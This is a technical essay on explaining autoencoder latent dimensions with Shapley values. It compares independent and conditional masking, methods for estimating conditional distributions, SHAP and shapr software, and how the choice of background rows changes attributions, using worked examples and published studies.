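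A linear autoencoder trained on these two sensors would instead learn a latent dimension such as (x₁ + x₂)/√2. At (1, 1), independent masking gives each sensor an attribution of about 0.71. Across the data, this latent dimension has a correlation of 0.95 with z = x₁, so a plot of one against the other would show a fairly tight line. The attributions clearly show that one encoder uses both sensors and the other uses only one, which an analyst who looked only at the latent values might not notice.

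### Debugging an encoder

Independent masking suits an engineer who wants to know whether an encoder uses a particular sensor. If the encoder is in evaluation mode and the sensor's attribution is not zero, then changing only that sensor's value changed the output at least once during the calculation, so the encoder must use the sensor. A zero for a single row is weaker evidence that the encoder ignores the sensor, because in a linear latent dimension a sensor at its background mean gets zero whatever its weight. Zeros across many rows with varied readings are much better evidence.

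Suppose the second sensor fails and its reading sticks at 5 while the first keeps working. The latent dimension z = x₁ is unaffected, as an engineer would expect from the second sensor's attribution of zero under independent masking. An engineer who relied on conditional attributions might have expected z to change. Independent masking also helps find mistakes in the data. If someone has left a batch number among the inputs, the engineer needs to know whether the encoder uses the batch number itself or only sensors that vary from batch to batch.

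The CLAIRE study used the Independent masker, so feature 13's high score on the semiconductor data means that the encoder uses that sensor's reading. The score does not establish whether what the sensor measures causes faulty products.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues call attributions from independent masking "true to the model" and recommend them for most cases where the aim is to explain the model itself. They tested the idea on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, using a logistic regression that predicted whether an applicant would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default each time. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the ranking from independent masking than when they followed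 the one from conditional masking.

That result is almost mathematically guaranteed. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting feature i to its mean lowers them by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's attribution under independent masking. Still, the experiment shows that these attributions can be used to predict what the model will do when someone changes one input and leaves the rest alone, which is usually what a person debugging an encoder wants to predict.

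Attributions from independent masking may be less useful to people who make decisions about individual cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably improved the participants' accuracy. Participants rated explanations significantly clearer than average only when the masking shuffled each column separately. Ratings for independent masking with whole background rows were slightly above average, but the difference could be chance. Conditional masking made participants more confident but not more accurate. The study gives little reason to prefer independent masking for case review, but it didn't ask participants to identify which inputs a model uses.

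### Runs on unrealistic inputs

Critics of independent masking object that it tests an encoder on inputs it will never receive. In the two-sensor example, suppose a background row is (−1.5, −1.3) and the known reading is x₂ = 1. The masker then produces (−1.5, 1). Fewer than one in 10,000 real rows would have such a large gap between the sensors. In Rozenfeld's example, a model takes a person's age and whether they have a driving licence as inputs, and masking can create licensed drivers under 16.

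This does no harm when z = x₁, because a linear function behaves the same way everywhere. But in an encoder with nonlinear layers, training constrains the output only near the training data, so elsewhere it may be more or less arbitrary. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe a model that matches the true relationship on realistic data and differs from it only on unrealistic inputs. The model would pass every ordinary accuracy test, but its attributions could differ greatly from those of the true relationship.

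Supporters reply that only unusual inputs can reveal which function an encoder computes. The SHAP author in the GitHub thread gave the example of two features that are always equal and a model that uses only one of them. On realistic rows, a model that returns x₁, one that returns x₂ and one that returns their average all give identical outputs, so an analyst could not tell them apart with any number of such rows. A single run with x₁ and x₂ set to different values would distinguish them. Rozenfeld adds that strange outputs on unrealistic inputs come from sparse data or from a model that extrapolates badly. Rozenfeld considers these practical problems that analysts can often reduce, but sees the fault in conditional masking as one of principle.

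Blöbaum and Minorics, who had helped to write the original causal argument, later looked for a compromise. With Taufiq, they kept the intervention but averaged only over filled-in rows that fall in a realistic region Z:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X on S = x on S), X in Z ]

Discarding filled-in rows outside Z protects the attributions from the encoder's behavior there, but it can again give credit to a feature the encoder ignores. Suppose Z contains the rows in which the two sensors differ by less than 1.26, which covers about 95% of the real data. When x₂ = 1 is known, the rule discards every filled-in row with x₁ below −0.26 or above 2.26. The average of x₁ over the remaining rows is about 0.6 instead of 0, and the ignored second sensor gets a credit of about 0.3. The analyst avoids the most unrealistic inputs but can no longer take a nonzero attribution as proof that the encoder uses the sensor.

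The reply about unusual inputs is strongest when the analyst wants to know which function the encoder computes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) instead studies what features reveal about a prediction in data like those the model normally receives. For that question, running the model on unrealistic inputs is a drawback, and the conditional value function is the relevant one.

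## The case for conditional masking

Suppose a log is missing the first sensor's reading and shows a reading of 1 for the second. An engineer would estimate the latent dimension z = x₁ as 0.8, because the two sensors have a correlation of 0.8. Under independent masking, v({2}) is 0, the same estimate the engineer would make with no readings. Supporters of conditional masking think this ignores information the analyst has. They hold that an attribution should measure how much learning a feature's value changes the best estimate of the output, and that the estimate should use only plausible combinations of readings.

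Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out to estimate SHAP values using Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of v(S). They argued that independent masking can approximate v(S) very badly when features are correlated. They also justified using the conditional expectation on the grounds that it has the smallest average squared error of any prediction made from the features in S. For an encoder, v(S) is therefore the best prediction of the latent dimension, by this measure, from the readings in S. A feature's attribution is the average change in that prediction when the feature's reading becomes known.

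### The two-sensor calculation

If a latent dimension is linear, Aas and colleagues showed that v(S) is simply the output with each hidden feature set to its average given the known ones. For two standardised, normally distributed sensors with correlation ρ, the average of x₂ given x₁ is ρx₁, and the average of x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂. With z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the value function is

v(∅) = 0

v({1}) = w₁x₁ + w₂ρx₁

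v({2}) = w₁ρx₂ + w₂x₂

v({1,2}) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Putting these into the two-feature Shapley formula gives

φ₁ = ½(w₁x₁ + w₂ρx₁) + ½(w₁x₁ − w₁ρx₂) = w₁x₁ + ½ρ(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

and swapping the labels gives

φ₂ = w₂x₂ + ½ρ(w₁x₂ − w₂x₁)

The first term in each line is the attribution under independent masking. The rest moves attribution from one sensor to the other without changing the total. For z = x₁ at the point (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, the transfer is 0.4. The first sensor's attribution is then 0.6 and the second's is 0.4, or 40% of the total, even though the encoder does not use the second sensor.

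The transfer can produce attributions even when the output is at its baseline. If the first sensor reads 0 and the second reads 1, then z is 0, but the attributions are −0.4 and 0.4. The second reading alone raises the expected z, and adding the first brings it back to 0. Over the data distribution, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.58 for the first sensor and 0.32 for the second, compared with 0.80 and 0 under independent masking. In a table with more sensors, a sensor the encoder ignores could easily rank above one it reads but gives a small weight.

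### Is the 40% a mistake?

The obvious objection is that these numbers misdescribe the encoder, since crediting a sensor that it never reads breaks the Dummy axiom.

Supporters accept this as a point about the encoder's formula, but they want the attributions to describe how the encoder behaves on real data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, distinguish a model's dependence on the information in a feature from its "algebraic dependence" on that feature. If two sensors always agree, for example, the formulas x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ give the same output on every row of real data. At (1, 1), independent masking gives them attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), while conditional masking gives all three (½, ½). An analyst who cares only about behavior on real data has no reason to want three different explanations.

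The information is also measurable. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* includes a simulation with the same correlation of 0.8, in which the model is 2x₁ + x₃ and does not use x₂. The study measured importance by how much a feature reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output. The true importance of x₁ and x₂ is 2.72 and 1.28 under conditional masking, compared with 4 and 0 under independent masking. In all 60 simulated datasets of 500 rows each, x₂ was significant under the conditional method.

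Someone who wants to hide a model's dependence on a feature can exploit independent masking. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed and everything else stayed the same. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Independent masking gave sex an importance of zero in the new network, while conditional masking gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor who relied on independent masking would have concluded that the model no longer depended on sex.

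This is the reverse of Sundararajan and Najmi's worry that conditional attributions could make a fair model look unfair. Both worries are justified, because conditional masking can reveal that a model's output still varies with sex through other features, but it cannot show whether those features are proxies for sex or have a legitimate role of their own.

A harder problem for supporters is that the attributions depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to health records of 25,535 people, predicting death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other features received relatively less, although the model did not use it. The effect can be large. If the data contain nine identical copies of the second sensor's column,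 the first sensor's attribution for z = x₁ at (1, 1) falls from 0.6 to 0.28, and the copies share the remaining 0.72. Analysts who want conditional attributions therefore have to choose which columns to include, with particular care over duplicated or nearly duplicated sensors.

### Evidence from plausible inputs

Some of the best evidence for conditional masking comes from outlier detection, a common use of autoencoders. Frye and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In a normal row, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the other number. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified all the outliers. The researchers counted an explanation as correct only if those five features had the five largest attributions.

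Explanations from independent masking were wrong for about a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional masking had a much lower error rate at every noise level. Independent masking often combined features from a row of zeros with features from a row of ones, which created new outliers unrelated to the row being explained. The test favours conditional masking in one respect, because the researchers had generated the data and could sample from the exact conditional distribution. With real data, they would have had to estimate it.

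Another of their experiments supports the claim that conditional attributions measure information. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had used LSD, given ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional attributions for the original forest, which they had computed without any retraining.

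Chen and colleagues call this kind of explanation "true to the data" and recommend it when the model is only a tool for studying something else. Their example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. When they ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP value, conditional masking found more of the 40 causal genes at each position in the ranking than independent masking did. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would not want to miss a causal gene because the lasso had picked a correlated one instead.

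The researchers also got about equally good results by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, and explaining it with independent masking. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours on a laptop. Many autoencoders may already spread weight in this way. With the linear autoencoder that weights the two sensors equally, for instance, both kinds of masking give the same attributions at (1, 1). Conditional masking is most useful when an encoder has picked only one feature from a correlated group.

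### Why the raw data are not enough

Averaging the outputs of the rows that match x on the known features works when there are only a few yes-or-no features. With continuous features, exact matches are so rare that the attributions can become meaningless.

Suppose x is one of the rows in the dataset and no other row shares any of its values. Knowing any single feature is then enough to identify x, so v(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature joins first accounts for the whole difference between f(x) and the baseline, and the rest add nothing. Each of the M features comes first in an equal share of the orders, so

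φᵢ = [f(x) − v(∅)] / M

for every feature. With 500 sensors, each one gets 0.2% of the total, whatever the encoder does. The attributions still add up correctly, so the usual check on the sum would not catch the failure.

Milder versions of the problem are harder to spot. According to Chen and colleagues, Sundararajan and Najmi conditioned on the raw data in this way. Some of the credit that unused features received in their diabetes example may therefore have come from having too few matching rows, rather than from real correlations. A regression model that memorises its training data can cause the same problem, because it can also identify a row from one or two features.

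### Estimating the conditional distribution

Practical methods make some assumption about how the features are related. The simplest is that they follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let H be the set of hidden features, μ the vector of feature means and Σ the covariance matrix, with subscripts picking out the relevant parts. The hidden features then follow a normal distribution with

mean = μ_H + Σ_HS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

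covariance = Σ_HH − Σ_HS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SH

The analyst estimates μ and Σ from the training data, draws values for the hidden features, and runs the encoder on the completed rows. For the two standardised sensors, the mean reduces to ρx₁ or ρx₂, depending on which sensor is observed.

Many sensor readings are skewed or have heavy tails. A Gaussian copula handles this by converting each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, applying the same formulas there, and converting the draws back. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the relationships between features are still modeled as Gaussian on the converted scale.

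Aas and colleagues also relaxed exact matching. Their empirical method averages the outputs over the training rows, weighting each row by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from x on the known features. The estimate is noisy when σ is small because only the closest rows contribute. A very large σ weights all rows equally, which is equivalent to independent masking. Close rows become scarce as the number of known features grows, so the researchers also tried using the empirical method for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian method for larger ones.

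They tested these methods on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional Shapley values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, independent masking was less accurate than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a stepwise model, independent masking had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.38 for the Gaussian method and 0.20 for the combined one. These tests have the same limitation as those of Janzing and colleagues, in the opposite direction. Because the researchers defined the conditional values as correct, the results show how well each method estimates those values but can't show whether they are the right values to estimate.

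The choice can matter in practice. In a mortgage model with 28 features, Aas and colleagues found a customer for whom the same group of features raised the predicted risk of default the most under the combined method and lowered it the most under independent masking.

More flexible methods learn the relationships from the data. A conditional inference tree splits the training rows into groups according to their known features, and the analyst draws the hidden values from the group that x falls into. Each coalition needs its own tree, so ten features need 1,022 trees. A masked variational autoencoder uses one network for all coalitions instead. It is separate from the autoencoder being explained and is used only to fill in hidden values. In Frye and colleagues' version, an additional encoder receives only the known features, with −1 in place of the hidden ones, and is trained to produce nearly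 the same latent distribution as an encoder that receives the whole row. A decoder then turns draws from that distribution into complete rows.

Because v(S) is the best squared-error prediction of f(x) from the known features, the analyst can train a regression model to estimate it without filling in any rows. The analyst can fit a separate model for every coalition, or a single surrogate model that takes a masked row and predicts the output for any coalition. Frye and colleagues found their surrogate more accurate than their masked autoencoder on all four datasets they tested, and it needed about a tenth as many model runs.

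Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared all these approaches in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They recommend a parametric method, such as the Gaussian one, if the analyst knows roughly what distribution the data follow. Otherwise, they suggest either a generative method, such as the masked autoencoder, or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained. For most encoders, that regression model would be a neural network.

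### Tabular foundation models

Fitting a separate regression for every coalition is usually accurate but slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tried to speed it up with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes training rows and new rows together and predicts the outcomes for the new rows in one pass, with no further training. Olsen and Christensen could therefore switch coalitions just by changing the columns they supplied.

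They tested it on five real datasets. Nobody knows the true Shapley values for these, so they measured the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over many rows and coalitions. Lower is better, but even a perfect method would not reach zero, because the known features do not fully determine the output. The table compares the best version of TabPFN against independent masking and the best competing method. The errors' units differ between models, so errors are comparable only within a row.

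| Dataset | Features | Model explained | Independent masking | Best competing method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | Projection pursuit regression | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | Projection pursuit regression | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Partial least squares | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
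| Adult | 14 | CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.041 | about 0.027 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the lowest error on the first three datasets, although its lead on Diabetes was very small. On the full Abalone data, it took about 4 minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for a masked variational autoencoder. On Adult, it took three days, compared with 35 days for the slower tree-based method. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the other methods on ordinary processors, so the hardware accounts for part of the difference.

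Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it was not the best method. That is fair for Adult but not for Wine, where its error was 82% higher than that of a random forest fitted to each coalition. On Wine, most versions of TabPFN were at best slightly better than independent masking. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the tree-based models being explained, whose outputs jump as their inputs change. An encoder's output normally changes continuously, so TabPFN may suit encoders better than it suited the Wine model. The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle. The largest of these datasets has 14 features and therefore 16,384 coalitions, but an autoencoder may have hundreds of inputs, so an analyst could sample only a small fraction of the coalitions.

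Even a good estimator can give false confidence when features are very strongly correlated. In the simulations in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance only 73% and 68% of the time for two features with a correlation of 0.9, and collecting more data did not solve the problem. The paper recommends reporting one importance for the whole group when correlations are that high, which would often be sensible for an autoencoder's inputs.

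### Many latent dimensions

The computation needed to explain 64 latent dimensions depends heavily on the estimation method. A method that draws hidden values, such as the Gaussian or masked-autoencoder method, models only the input data, so the analyst can run the encoder once on each filled-in row and use the result for all 64 dimensions. The same sampler would also work for a retrained encoder if the data stayed the same.

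A regression method predicts one output at a time, so each latent dimension needs its own fit. With 14 features and 64 latent dimensions, fitting every coalition except the empty and full ones takes 16,382 × 64 regressions, or about a million. A neural-network surrogate can reduce this number by predicting all 64 values together, but the analyst still has to retrain it whenever the encoder changes.

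Chen and colleagues showed that, for a linear model with normally distributed inputs, the slow part of the calculation depends only on the covariance matrix. For a linear encoder, an analyst can therefore do that part once and then get the attributions for every row and latent dimension by multiplying matrices.

### What the software offers

The most complete software for conditional masking is shapr, an R package with a Python wrapper called shaprpy. It supports Gaussian, copula, empirical, tree, masked-autoencoder and regression methods (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), and can use different methods for coalitions of different sizes. It also reports the same error measure that Olsen and Christensen used, so analysts can compare methods on their own data. In an example with seven features, it explained 146 predictions with conditional inference trees in about ten seconds, using 40 of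 the 128 coalitions.

An analyst can explain any encoder in shapr by supplying a function that returns one latent dimension. shapr's main function accepts only one number per row, so 64 latent dimensions take 64 separate calls. Jullum and colleagues note that each call models the conditional distributions again, which loses the main advantage of the sampling methods. The package has a function that avoids this repetition for time-series forecasts, but not for general models with several outputs.

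Jullum and colleagues surveyed existing software and found that almost every package used only independent masking. The exception they single out is shapiq, which offers conditional masking through a simple tree-based regression method for estimating v(S).

Neither of the SHAP library's two apparent alternatives provides conditional masking for a general encoder. The Partition masker arranges features in a hierarchy, usually by grouping correlated ones together. SHAP then calculates Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that divides the credit among groups and then among each group's members. With one level of groups, no coalition splits more than one group, which avoids many unrealistic inputs. But the masker still fills in missing features by independent masking, so a known sensor reading can be paired with an inconsistent one from the sensor most correlated with it. For the two-sensor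 encoder, the Owen values at (1, 1) are 1 and 0, the same as under independent masking.

The Impute masker does use correlations, but it works only with SHAP's explainer for linear models. It stores the means and covariances needed for the linear calculation but cannot fill in rows for other models. A Python user with a nonlinear encoder can write a custom masker that draws hidden values from the Gaussian formulas above. SHAP will run the encoder on the filled-in rows and return attributions for all the latent dimensions together, so the user needs to estimate the means and covariances only once.

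## The case for choosing the background to fit the question

Analysts have to choose background rows for any kind of masking. Merrick and Taly (2019) argued in *The Explanation Game* that this choice should be deliberate, although analysts often treat it as a technical detail and take a sample of the training data. In Merrick and Taly's view, an attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than the outputs it gives for the background rows. Changing the background therefore changes the question, even if the encoder and the input stay the same.

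Merrick and Taly took the idea from research in cognitive psychology, which suggests that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. What counts as normal depends on who is asking. Suppose grading software gives a student's work a B+. The student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so they would compare it with work that got an A−, not with everything the software has graded. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise assumes that people who ask for an explanation already have a contrasting outcome in mind.

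If the background is a sample of all the data, SHAP compares an input's output with the average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no input with that average output. For example, if a latent dimension is close to −1 for one product and close to 1 for another, its average is near 0, a value that neither product has.

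### Averaging over background rows

Merrick and Taly avoid this difficulty by splitting the attributions into comparisons with individual rows. Let vₖ(S) be the output when every hidden feature takes its value from background row bₖ. Independent masking averages these outputs over the n rows, so when feature i joins the coalition, the change in v is the average of the changes in the vₖ:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = (1/n) Σₖ [ vₖ(S ∪ {i}) − vₖ(S) ]

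The Shapley formula multiplies these changes by fixed weights and adds them up, so it makes no difference whether the averaging over rows happens before or after. If φᵢ(k) is feature i's attribution with bₖ as the only background row, then

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ φᵢ(k)

For each background row bₖ, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(bₖ), the difference between the encoder's outputs on two actual inputs. An ordinary SHAP value is the average of these attributions over many background rows.

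Attributions from conditional masking can't be broken down this way because the rows it uses change with the coalition. When no sensors are known, it uses all the data, but once the second sensor is known, it gives more weight to rows with a similar reading on that sensor. Merrick and Taly left conditional masking out of their framework, partly because it can credit features that a model doesn't use.

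A single unit of a neural network is enough to show how much the choice of rows matters. Let

z = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This is a rectified linear unit, one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. Its output is zero until the sum of the two readings passes 1, and then rises with the sum. At x = (1, 1) the output is 1. The table gives the value function and the attributions for two possible background rows.

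| Background row | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with (0, 0), both readings are higher, and the output rises only if both change, so they share the credit. In the row (1, 0), the first sensor already reads 1, so it can't explain any of the difference.

If a fraction p of the background rows are (1, 0) and the rest are (0, 0), averaging gives

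φ₁ = (1 − p)/2 and φ₂ = (1 + p)/2

The attributions are 0.4 and 0.6 when p = 20%, and 0.1 and 0.9 when p = 80%. Both backgrounds give a baseline of 0 and a total of 1, so an analyst who checked only those would see no difference. In a linear latent dimension, the first sensor's attribution would depend only on its background mean, but here it also depends on which readings occur together. A background split evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each sensor 0.5, the same as (0, 0) alone, although neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) gives equal attributions on its own.

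Merrick and Taly give an invented hiring example in which a moving company's model recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, this is the same function as the unit above. In their data, 10% of applicants are neither male nor good lifters, 40% are men who lift poorly, and 50% are men who lift well. For a man who lifts well, independent masking gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because most applicants are male. If the background instead contains all four combinations equally often, each feature gets 0.375. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would probably find the equal split more informative, because the first background makes being male look minor even though the model strictly requires it.

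### When the average hides the comparisons

Averaging can also make an important feature look unimportant. The rectified unit's attributions at (1, 1) are −1 and 1 against the background row (2, 0), and 1 and −1 against (0, 2). With one copy of each row in the background, both sensors' attributions average to zero, even though each sensor has a large effect in both comparisons.

Merrick and Taly found something similar in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But when they looked at each background row separately, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of them. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others.

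One suggestion is to group the background rows by the attributions they produce, then average within each group. This was tried on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, to explain a surprisingly low score for someone with many years of education. Averaged over all the background rows, capital gains received −0.03. In one cluster, with 4.4% of the rows and mostly people with scores close to 1, capital gains received −0.70. In another, with 2.1% of the rows, education received −0.47. In the largest, with 55% of the rows, every feature received almost nothing because those people's scores were already low. An analyst could do the same for a latent dimension by keeping the attributions for each background row instead of only their average.

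### XOmiVAE

In *XOmiVAE*, Withnell, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried different reference samples on a real encoder. They trained a variational autoencoder on gene activity in 9,081 tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which covered 33 tumour types and included 407 normal samples. The encoder compressed 58,043 genes into 128 latent dimensions, and a small classifier predicted tumour type from the latent means μ. They explained both the latent means and the classifier's outputs with Deep SHAP, the method behind SHAP's deep explainer, and ranked genes by mean absolute SHAP value over samples with the same label.

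They first explained the classifier's output for invasive breast cancer against two backgrounds, random training samples and normal breast tissue. The two lists of top 50 genes shared 25 genes. With the random samples, the top gene was *SCGB2A2*, which codes for a protein highly specific to breast tissue. That makes sense when most of the comparison samples come from other organs, because a gene that marks breast tissue helps to distinguish breast cancer from lung or kidney cancer, but is less useful for distinguishing it from healthy breast tissue. With normal breast tissue as the background, the top genes had stronger links to the material surrounding cells, which plays a part in the progression of breast cancer.

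Their test on the encoder itself used two subtypes of breast cancer, luminal B and basal-like. A statistical test showed that latent dimension 100 best separated the two. They explained the mean of this dimension for luminal B samples, first with basal-like samples as the background and then with samples of the three other subtypes combined. They compared the top 100 genes with published gene sets.

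With the basal-like background, four of the five best-matching gene sets concerned either differences between luminal and basal tumours or the oestrogen receptor, which luminal B tumours have and basal-like tumours lack. With the broader background, sets from studies of ductal and nasopharyngeal cancer replaced two of those four in the top five. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is unclear because the published tables list identical overlap counts and p-values, in the same order, beside different gene sets. Someone almost certainly copied one column of numbers by mistake.

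In another test, they looked for the genes that most influenced latent dimension 78, which differed strongly between female and male samples, and used samples of the opposite sex as the background. *XIST*, which helps switch off one of the two X chromosomes in women, ranked fourth. The top five scores ranged only from 0.00031 to 0.00029, so its exact rank means little.

The results also depended on which samples were explained against the background. With random training samples as the background, the top genes for dimension 42 were mainly related to immune responses for lung cancer samples, but to blood circulation for breast cancer samples. A label such as "the immune dimension" would therefore have been misleading.

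Withnell and colleagues also checked the attributions against lists of known disease genes. Their gene rankings for the classifier agreed with these lists somewhat better than rankings from three other methods did. Disrupting the most important latent dimension for a tumour type cut the classifier's accuracy on that type by about 12 percentage points on average, and disrupting the top three together cut it by 96 points. These results suggest that the attributions identified features the classifier used. They don't favour any one background, because each background fits a different biological question.

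### Four common backgrounds

A factory example with the rectified unit shows how the usual background choices differ. Suppose 95% of the training rows come from normal operation, with readings (0, 0), and 5% come from earlier faults, with readings (1, 0). A new fault has readings (1, 1), and an engineer wants to know why z is 1.

| Background | Question | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | Why is z high compared with the usual mix of rows? | 0.475 | 0.525 |
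| Normal operation only | Why is z high compared with normal operation? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced classes | Why is z high compared with an equal mix of normal and faulty rows? | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Near neighbours | Why is z high compared with the most similar rows? | 0 | 1 |

The nearest neighbours of (1, 1) are the earlier faults, so using them as the background assigns all the credit to the second sensor. An engineer who wants to know what has gone wrong needs the comparison with normal operation, in which both sensors receive credit. An engineer who already knows about the earlier faults and wants to know what is new about this one would do better with the nearest neighbours.

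A background of all the training data suits general descriptions of a latent dimension. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as unimportant if their distributions match. This is reasonable for a random split, but less so if the analyst trained the encoder on last year's data and is explaining this month's.

A background of normal operation suits fault-finding. The nearest equivalent in Merrick and Taly's work is a loan model trained on LendingClub data. One high-income applicant had a predicted default risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval. With all applicants as the background, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of about zero. With only accepted applicants as the background, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both cases, at 0.10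 and 0.11. Someone who relied on the first background would have told the applicant that income and credit score had nothing to do with the rejection.

*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends balancing the classes in both the background and the rows to be explained, because otherwise the explanations may mostly reflect the majority class. However, a balanced background no longer resembles the population. In the factory example, half of the background rows are faults, a proportion no engineer would see in practice.

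Evidence on the effects of balancing is limited. In *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2024), Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues balanced the records of diabetes patients by adding synthetic cases of the rarer class. Mean absolute SHAP values tended to be higher with the balanced data. However, each model's training rows also served as its background, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the background.

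Near neighbours make the comparison more specific. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, explained unusual electricity readings by comparing each one with similar rows from the training data. They measured similarity with a cosine score that gave more weight to features important to the model overall. Across five datasets and ten kinds of model, this reduced the variation between repeated runs by about 38% on average. Similar rows produce similar attributions, so some reduction is expected and isn't evidence that near neighbours are the right comparison. Near neighbours can also hide what an encoder does. If the rectified unit's nearest neighbour is (0.9, 0.9), each sensor gets just 0.1, and the engineer learns nothing about the threshold that keeps z at zero in normal operation.

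Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes a fifth option, using only real rows whose outputs are close to the average output. This addresses the complaint that the average output may belong to no real input, but it can also change the attributions substantially. Hentschel's test model was (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with independent normal features and an average output of 2. When the background is the whole population, each feature's attribution averages zero over the population. Restricting the background to near-average rows shifted those averages to about 0.62 for x₁ and −0.56 for x₂, because rows with an output near 2 tend to have a high x₂.

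Hentschel presents this as the natural background for asking why an output differs from the average. But rows with the same output can have very different inputs. In the factory example, both the normal rows and the earlier faults have z = 0, so selecting rows by output would keep all of them, and the engineer would still have to choose between them. The method is also harder to use for a whole encoder, since few rows are likely to be close to the average on 64 latent dimensions at once.

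The freedom to choose a background is also a weakness of the contrastive view. Someone who dislikes an attribution can look for a background that gives a different one, and *RelShap* cites earlier work in which a manipulated background substantially distorted SHAP explanations. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the reference they used along with their other assumptions. Writing down the question and the eligible rows before computing any attributions would help even more. A well-chosen background also doesn't make the masked inputs realistic, since the masker still mixes background rows with the row being explained.

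### Should distant data matter?

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue in *VARSHAP* that distant data should not influence the explanation of a single input at all. They simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, with two measurements per patient, x₁ and x₂. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome was x₁ + 0.2x₂. In the second, only group C's formula changed, to x₁ − 0.05x₁x₂. They then explained the model's output at (0, 0), the centre of group A, where they had designed both datasets to make the model behave identically.

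SHAP's attributions changed anyway. The attribution to x₁ increased, and the one to x₂ went from positive to negative. This happened both with trained neural networks and with the true formulas used as the model, so training errors were not the cause.

Their alternative, VARSHAP, replaces background rows with random noise added to the actual values of the hidden features, then measures the variance of the output. A feature's importance is how much that variance falls, on average, when the feature's value is fixed. For a linear latent dimension with independent noise, the size of the attribution is wᵢ² times the variance of the noise added to feature i. At (1, 1), the rectified unit responds equally to both sensors, so small noise of equal variance would give them equal importance, whatever the rest of the data looked like.

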